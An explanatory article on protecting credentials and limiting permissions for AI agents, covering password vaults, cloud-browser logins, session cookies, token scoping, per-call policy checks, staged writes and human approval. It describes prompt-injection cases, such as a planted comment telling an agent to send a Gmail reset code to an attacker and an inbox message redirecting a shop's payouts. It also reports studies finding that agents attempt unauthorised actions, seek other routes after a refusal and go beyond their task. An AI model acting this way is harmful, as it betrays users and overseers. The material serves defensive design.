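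The same weakness is more obvious in the command-line program that agent-browser's *Security* documentation describes. The program stores passwords in a local vault, and the agent logs in by running a command that contains only the name of a saved login. The password stays out of the model's context if the developer saves it from their own terminal instead of asking the agent to do it. agent-browser encrypts the vault, but by default it keeps the key in the same hidden folder as the vault, in the user's home directory. File permissions keep other users out, but they don't stop an agent running as the same user from reading the vault and key. If the agent's sandbox blocks the folder, a copy of agent-browser running in that sandbox can't log in, just as the shop's tests can't run without `.env`.

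### Typing the password into OpenAI's browser

OpenAI's current design has the user type the password. ChatGPT Work, its product for longer tasks, has a cloud browser that runs on a separate computer at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, as of November 2026, ChatGPT pauses at a supported login page, and a second model checks the request and the destination for signs of phishing. ChatGPT then shows the user a secure sign-in form. The user can look at the website's address and a preview of the form before entering the username, password and any second code.

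OpenAI says that these credentials go directly to the remote browser, that the model can't see them and that ChatGPT doesn't store them. As recently as July, OpenAI told users that the cloud browser didn't accept credentials or sign in to websites. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* dates the change to 25 August.

The user can also take over the whole browser when ChatGPT gets stuck. This was the normal way to log in with ChatGPT agent, an earlier product that OpenAI has discontinued. OpenAI promised on its *ChatGPT agent* help page that "screenshots are not captured" while the user was in control. Its November page about the cloud browser doesn't include that promise. Takeover may well work the same way there, but the documented protection covers only what the user enters in the sign-in form.

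This matters because the form doesn't always work. In August, MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reported that the reviewer couldn't get the feature to work in Safari on a Mac. On an iPhone, a simple site showed the form and accepted the login, but Apple's affiliate dashboard required the user to take over and solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors. A user who has taken over the browser for this may also type the password there.

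ChatGPT's desktop app also has a built-in browser. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* told users to enter credentials only in the browser, never in the chat. ChatGPT can see the same page as the user. A password field that shows only dots would hide the password from a screenshot, but OpenAI doesn't describe a pause like the one in 1Password for Claude.

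### Stored logins in a hosted browser

A job that runs every night can't rely on a person to type the password. Companies that rent out remote browsers for agents can fill in stored logins without anyone present. Steel's *Credentials API*, an undated page about a beta feature, describes one such service. A developer uploads a username and password for one origin, which is a website's protocol, hostname and port, and turns on credentials for a browser session. Steel then loads a script into each page to look for a login form. When it finds one on the right origin, it decrypts the login, fills in the fields, blurs them so that a vision model can't read them, and submits the form. The agent only has to wait, typically for about two seconds.

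Blurring protects against screenshots, but may not protect against a program that reads the page. Two of the sample programs in Steel's *Automate logins with the Credentials API* repeatedly check the username field until the stored value appears, which confirms that Steel has filled in the form. The samples don't read the password, but Steel's description of how it fills in the form doesn't suggest anything would stop a script from reading the password then too. Submitting the form immediately leaves less time for this.

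Steel's *Keep Login Secrets Out of Browser-Agent Prompts* suggests turning off automatic submission so that a person or program can check the website before the login is submitted. This approval step is useful, but the password stays in the page until the login is approved. 1Password for Claude asks for approval before it fills in anything, which seems a better order.

Kernel, a competitor, says that nobody can retrieve stored credentials through its API after saving them, and that it never logs them or passes them to a model. As with Steel, the developer has to trust the company with the passwords, whereas 1Password for Claude keeps them on the user's Mac while delivering them.

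### What the agent holds after login

After login, the website accepts the browser's session cookie in place of the password. The browser sends the cookie automatically, so the agent doesn't need to read it. The agent can then open any page and press any button that the website makes available to the user.

The web-shop developer moved the payment company's API token into a broker, but an agent signed in to the developer's account could still get a token. The company's settings page may display the existing token or have a button that creates a new one. The agent could open that page while looking for the cause of the error, and the token would then be in its context. A separate account without access to API keys would avoid this, if the payment company offers one.

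An email account is even more sensitive, because other websites send password resets to it. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent gives the example of a malicious comment that directs the agent to fetch a reset code from Gmail and send it to an attacker's website. The agent doesn't need to know the user's email password for this attack to work.

Session cookies are bearer credentials. Notebookcheck notes that the cookie in OpenAI's cloud browser is enough to enter an account without the password or second factor. OpenAI says that a login persists for future tasks until it expires. The MacStories reviewer signed in on an iPhone and was still signed in when using the cloud browser from a Mac.

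Some tools save sessions deliberately. Steel can capture cookies and other browser storage from one session and load them into the next, which it recommends for websites with sign-in steps that its password filling can't handle. Until the website ends the session, the saved file can let someone into the account without any login checks. A developer should protect the file like a password and keep it out of folders that the agent can read.

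An agent may not need to log in if the user is already signed in. OpenAI recommends its Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's existing browser profile, which probably has active sessions on dozens of websites. The cloud browser is safer in this respect because it starts without the user's sessions. As of June 2026, OpenAI's Atlas browser also had a logged-out mode in which OpenAI said the agent wouldn't use existing cookies.

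Users can clear a website's data in the cloud browser's settings, which signs ChatGPT out of that site. But a stolen copy of the cookie works until it expires or the user ends the session on the website, usually by signing out on all devices.

### One-time codes and passkeys

Many websites ask for a one-time code after the password. An authenticator app calculates the code from the current time and a secret shared with the website, so a code that ends up in an agent's transcript is useless a minute or so later. The shared secret is as sensitive as a password, because anyone who has it can calculate every future code.

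1Password for Claude, Steel and Kernel can all fill in these codes automatically, but the password and the code then come from the same vault, so someone who breaks into it gets both. Kernel also lets a developer store only the shared secret and have a person enter the password each time, which keeps the two apart.

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays on the user's device or in a password manager, and the website has only the public key. To log in, the website sends a random challenge, the device signs it, and the website checks the signature. OpenAI, which offers passkeys for its accounts, says a fingerprint, face scan, device PIN or touch on a hardware key protects them. The agent has no password to see or type, and a signature copied from one login doesn't work for the next. The browser also ties each signature to the website's domain,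 so a signature obtained by a look-alike site doesn't work on the real one.

Agents can't use passkeys much yet. 1Password for Claude doesn't support them, and the sign-in form in OpenAI's cloud browser asks for a username, password and codes. A passkey on a phone normally works only when the phone is near the computer running the browser, which is a problem when that computer is in a data centre. If the browser runs on the user's own machine, the user can approve the passkey sign-in and then let the agent continue.

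After a login with a passkey or one-time code, the website still issues a session cookie, and the agent can still do whatever the account allows. Some websites require the passkey or a new code again before a sensitive action, such as creating an API key. That helps as long as the user has to approve the request and the vault doesn't fulfill it automatically.

### Look-alike sites, visible passwords and approval by habit

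| Risk | 1Password for Claude (undated) | OpenAI's sign-in form (November 2026) | Steel's stored logins (undated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike site | Fills in a login only on websites saved with it | A second model checks for phishing, and the user can check the address | By default, fills in a login only on its exact origin |
| "Show password" button | Claude pauses, and 1Password submits or clears the form | The model can't see what the user enters, according to OpenAI | By default, blurs the fields and submits the form |
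| Scripts on the login page | Can read the password | Can read the password | Can read the password |
| Approval by habit | Biometric prompt for each request | User has to type the password, but only until the session is saved | No approval by default |

Matching the address is the most reliable defence against a look-alike site, because a program compares every character, unlike a hurried person. It can still fail if the user overrides it. On its help page, 1Password advises users who don't see the right login suggested to edit the saved website to match the sign-in page. This is good advice if a company has moved its login page, but it would remove the protection on a look-alike site.

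OpenAI's form relies on a model and the user, both of which can be fooled. Notebookcheck reports that password managers work with the form, but a password manager normally checks the address of the page it is filling. If the form is part of ChatGPT's own page, that check may not cover the website that will receive the password.

A "show password" button displays the password as plain text, and an agent could click it by accident while looking for the login button. The next screenshot would then contain the password. This risk exists only while the password is in the field, which is why 1Password and Steel submit the form immediately after filling it. During a manual takeover, the user should check that the login succeeded, or clear the field, before handing the browser back to the agent.

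In all of these designs, the login page's own scripts can read the password. 1Password lists this as an accepted risk and notes that it also applies when people log in. A badly built website could also display the password on the next page, where the agent would read it. A passkey avoids both problems because the page never receives anything reusable.

Approval by habit is the hardest problem to fix with software. Symless' *Plans for Wayland permission dialogs* describes permission fatigue on Linux desktops. Its author, who works on a program for sharing a keyboard between computers, had written a tool named accept-portal-dialog and hoped it would become obsolete. A fingerprint prompt is harder to automate, but a user who sees ten a day may touch the sensor without reading which login Claude wants. OpenAI asks less often because it saves the session, so one careful decision covers every later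 task on that website. For important accounts, clearing the session after each task is probably worth the extra login.

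## How can an agent's permissions be limited when it holds no secret?

In the web shop, a broker now holds the payment token and the agent never sees it. Suppose the token can also change the bank account that receives the shop's takings, and a stranger writes to the support inbox that the account has changed and gives a new number. If the agent reads the message and believes it, it asks the payment company to update the account. The broker confirms that the request is going to the right host and adds the token. The shop's income then goes to the stranger, who never had the token.

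In *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (Zorz, 2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, calls a proxy that adds credentials to any request "a confused deputy waiting for instructions."

### The confused deputy

The phrase comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler was in a directory named SYSX and recorded statistics in a file there, so the company let it write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

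The user had no right to change the billing file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority both from the user who ran it and from its own permission, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Checking for forbidden filenames wouldn't have worked well, because SYSX held other sensitive files and some people could legitimately send output there. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, then found that some programs needed more than two.

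Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not give one to the compiler.

An agent can fail in the same way. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to list everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, and it answers using its own access. Thakker's rule would prevent this. It requires that an agent working for one person have its own identity, that each request also carry that person's identity, and that the agent be able to do only what both are allowed to do.

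That rule doesn't protect the shop's bank account, because the developer is allowed to change it. The instruction came from someone who isn't a user of the system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy in which untrusted content gets the agent to act with the user's authority. The paper notes that the agent needs permission to read an inbox, which is also a source of hostile instructions. Capabilities are also harder to apply here, because the agent takes the account number from a message instead of receiving it from the developer.

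### Narrower tokens

Least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, means giving a program only the access its job requires. For an agent, this usually starts with limiting what the token allows, whether the agent or a broker holds it.

| Measure | What it limits | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only token | Changes and deletions | Reading and leaking everything the token covers |
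| Token for one repository | Which code the holder can reach | Any permitted action in that repository |
| OAuth scope | Kinds of action | Any amount or recipient, unless the service defines narrower scopes |
| Audience restriction | Which service accepts the token | Misuse at that service |
| Short lifetime | How long a stolen copy works | Misuse before the token expires |
| Key-bound token | Who can use the token | Misuse by the agent or broker that has the key |

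An OAuth scope is a named permission, such as `files:read`, that a program requests and the user approves. The service decides which scopes exist. Some services offer other ways to limit a token's permissions. For example, AWS can attach a further policy to the temporary keys it issues, according to Hartman.

Token exchange, an OAuth standard published as RFC 8693, is a more general method. A program sends its existing token to an authorisation server and asks for a different one. The server can return a token that works for less time, at another service or for fewer actions. The server's policy determines how much narrower the new token is. The broker should make the exchange outside the agent's reach, because an agent that also holds the original token keeps all of its original permissions. Thakker similarly warns that a refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens, is in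 effect a long-lived secret when it is left beside a short-lived token.

The key-bound tokens that Hartman recommends use the DPoP standard (RFC 9449) and work only with a private key that the client holds. The client sends a new signed proof with each request that includes its method, address and time, so a thief can't reuse an old proof for a different request. But *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) points out that holding a token doesn't establish that the person who prompted an action had the authority for it. In the web shop, the broker could hold the private key and correctly sign the request to change the bank account.

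### Repository-hours

Multiplying the number of repositories a token can access by the hours it stays valid gives a rough measure of exposure for comparing tokens. A token for 40 repositories that lasts 90 days has an exposure of 40 × 90 × 24 = 86,400 repository-hours.

| Repositories | Lifetime | Repository-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90 days | 86,400 |
| 1 | 90 days | 2,160 |
| 40 | 1 hour | 40 |
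| 1 | 1 hour | 1 |

Narrowing the token to one repository cuts the exposure by a factor of 40, and shortening its lifetime to an hour cuts the exposure by a factor of 2,160. The second reduction is less useful than it looks, because a program can copy a repository in seconds.

The measure also doesn't distinguish read access from write access. A token that can read 40 repositories of documentation for an hour scores 40, and one that can change the live shop's code for an hour scores 1, though the second could do far more damage. The measure doesn't account for how likely theft is, either.

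An agent that gets a new one-hour token every hour for 90 days has access for as long as an agent with one 90-day token. A stolen one-hour token is much less useful than a stolen 90-day token, but an agent that follows planted instructions is equally dangerous in both cases. Only narrower permissions, or fewer hours in which the agent has any token, would reduce that danger.

### Where scopes are too coarse

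A shop might need its agent to refund customers up to €50, but the payment company may offer only a general permission to issue refunds. *Back to the Future*, an undated article by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says ordinary API keys give broad access with no finer limits, and moving to modern protocols doesn't automatically fix this. It mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a program request more specific permission, such as for one payment of a stated amount to a stated account, if the service supports the extension.

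Keeping a token in a broker doesn't reduce what the token permits, so when a service's scopes are too coarse, someone has to check each request.

### Checking each call outside the model

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) separates two controls that developers often confuse. A capability gate determines which tools an agent has, while per-call authorisation determines whether the agent may make a particular call with the values it supplies. A gate can give the agent a tool for updating bank accounts, and a type check can confirm that the new account number is well formed, but neither can establish whose account it is.

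Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company, and of two popular agent frameworks, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex. All three had capability gates, but by default none checked the values in each call against a policy before running it. Developers can add such a check themselves, and Stripe's remote service may do more than its public code shows.

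ScopeGate, the control proposed in the paper, is ordinary code between the model and the tools. It refuses a call if any of these checks fails:

- The tool is on the operator's list.
- Restricted values, such as account numbers, are on an approved list.
- Any payment is within a fixed limit.
- Actions that must not run twice carry a key that identifies repeats.

Any error also leads to a refusal. The operator has to write the policy without using any model output, because planted text that can change the agent's request could otherwise change the approved list too.

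In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain ran a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account. ScopeGate blocked the same call and all 48 prepared attempts to get past it. An attacking model then had 40 tries and received the reason for each refusal. All 29 of its unauthorised calls failed. These results are encouraging, though a program that compares an account number with a short list ought to pass. A bug in an earlier version of ScopeGate was a more useful finding, because it shows that a policy check needs testing like any other program. That version accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that never counts as greater than a limit.

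The value of such a check depends partly on the model. Mellafe Zuvic also reports a related benchmark of 27 models, in which the cheaper models attempted an unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for flagship models. One flagship made no attempts. A company that runs a cheap model on thousands of support messages a day would probably benefit most from the check.

ScopeGate is well suited to checking the bank account, because the shop can list its real accounts in advance, but less suited to deciding whether a customer deserves a refund. It also checks payments one at a time, so 100 refunds of €50 could each pass and cost the shop €5,000. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, list limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions among the main unsolved problems.

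### GitHub's staged writes

GitHub Agentic Workflows uses separate containers to keep secrets from the agent. It also delays every change the agent tries to make because, according to GitHub, an agent with no secrets could still flood a project with pointless issues or post objectionable links.

While the agent is working, it can read from GitHub but can't write to it. To open an issue or a pull request (a proposed change to the code), it submits a request to a separate MCP server, which saves the request in a buffer. After the agent exits, fixed programs process the buffer. They reject kinds of change that the workflow's author didn't allow and limit the number of changes, for example to three pull requests per run. They also check the content, for example to remove web addresses, and remove secrets. GitHub applies only the changes that pass.

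The cap limits the combined effect of a run, which a check on each call doesn't. The agent also can't reword a refused request and try again, because it has already stopped. For the same reason, it presumably can't open a pull request, see the automated test results and fix any failures in the same run.

Content checks can miss problems such as a subtle security flaw in a pull request, where there is nothing for a filter to remove, so someone still has to review the code before merging it. Thakker likewise recommends that agents that manage servers be allowed to propose changes, but that applying them require a separate permission and the usual review.

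The web shop could handle refunds in stages. The agent would propose them, a program would compare each with the original order and enforce a daily limit on the total, and a person would release the unusual ones.

### What human approval catches

A person can recognise problems that no rule covers. The web-shop developer knows that the shop hasn't changed banks, and would probably refuse a request clearly worded as "send all future income to this new account". Approval works less well when the request is a line of code and is the fiftieth the developer has had to review that day.

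The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), published to support replacing most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that evaluates each action. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands and missed only six that the testers had refused.

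Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own code. The article also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the study. Still, these limitations don't easily explain the drop over a session, which is consistent with ordinary use, where people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. Some of those rejections are presumably about taste rather than safety, but the rate suggests that people read the plans.

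Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether standing rules help people who aren't programmers. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user asked for. One group approved actions one by one, another had a model review them, and a third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

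The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the group asked to approve everything. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group. These figures imply that the group with rules blocked about 40% of the overreach and the other group about 60%. These rates are far higher than Anthropic's testers managed, perhaps because there were only a few prompts and they described everyday consequences. The three designs differed in several ways, so the study can't show why the group with rules blocked less.

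Better approval prompts might help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, such as a script's name but not what the script would do. Describing a single command more clearly still may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. For example, an earlier step may have put customer records in the file that the agent now asks to upload.

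Refusing a request may not stop an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents look for another route after a refusal and can go beyond their task while staying within their permissions.

Asking people for approval less often seems the best use of their attention. Anthropic has reported that sandboxing cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Kenney and colleagues would still require approval for transfers, deletion, publication, privilege changes, bulk exports, changes to live systems and expensive calls. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

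### Official guidance

NIST has not finished any guidance specifically on agent identity. In February 2026 it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and asked for comments by 2 April. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses. The undated project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments and links to a summary of those received. (The page now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper had "AI".)

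NIST's article recommends giving agents their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system operating them, instead of letting them borrow a user's login. It also advises making tokens short-lived, narrow in scope and limited to one service, and using DPoP to protect against token theft. It warns that frequent approval requests train people to click "allow".

According to Kenney and colleagues' summary, OWASP advises developers to handle privileged operations in code instead of giving tokens to the model, run tools with the user's own permissions, and request the smallest scopes that work.

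The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has the most detailed rules, because programs have to follow them to work together. Its *Authorization* specification (28 July 2026 version) requires a client to specify which MCP server a token is for, and the server to reject any token not issued for it. A server also must not pass a client's token to another service. These rules stop one server from reusing a token elsewhere, but clients still send ordinary bearer tokens, so a thief can use a stolen token at the server it was issued for.

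The rules on scopes are weaker. Clients should request only the scopes they need, based on a list the server sends when it refuses the first request. If the server sends no list, the client requests every scope it advertises. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns of the likely result, which is that a stolen token gives broad access because the server advertised every scope and the client requested them all. The design therefore relies on servers advertising very few scopes. A client that later needs another scope should request its earlier ones again too, so its access tends to grow during a long job.

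The same guidance describes a confused deputy within MCP. Some servers connect many client programs to an outside service but use a single identity there. Once a user has approved that identity, the outside service may skip its consent screen, so a malicious client can use the approval the user gave to another client. The server must therefore ask the user to approve each client separately.

Authorisation is optional in MCP, and the authorisation specification covers only servers reached over the web. A local server that communicates through standard input and output should get its credentials from the environment instead. The specification's limits on audience and scope therefore don't apply when a developer runs such a server on a laptop, and the token may be in an environment variable that the agent's shell can also read.
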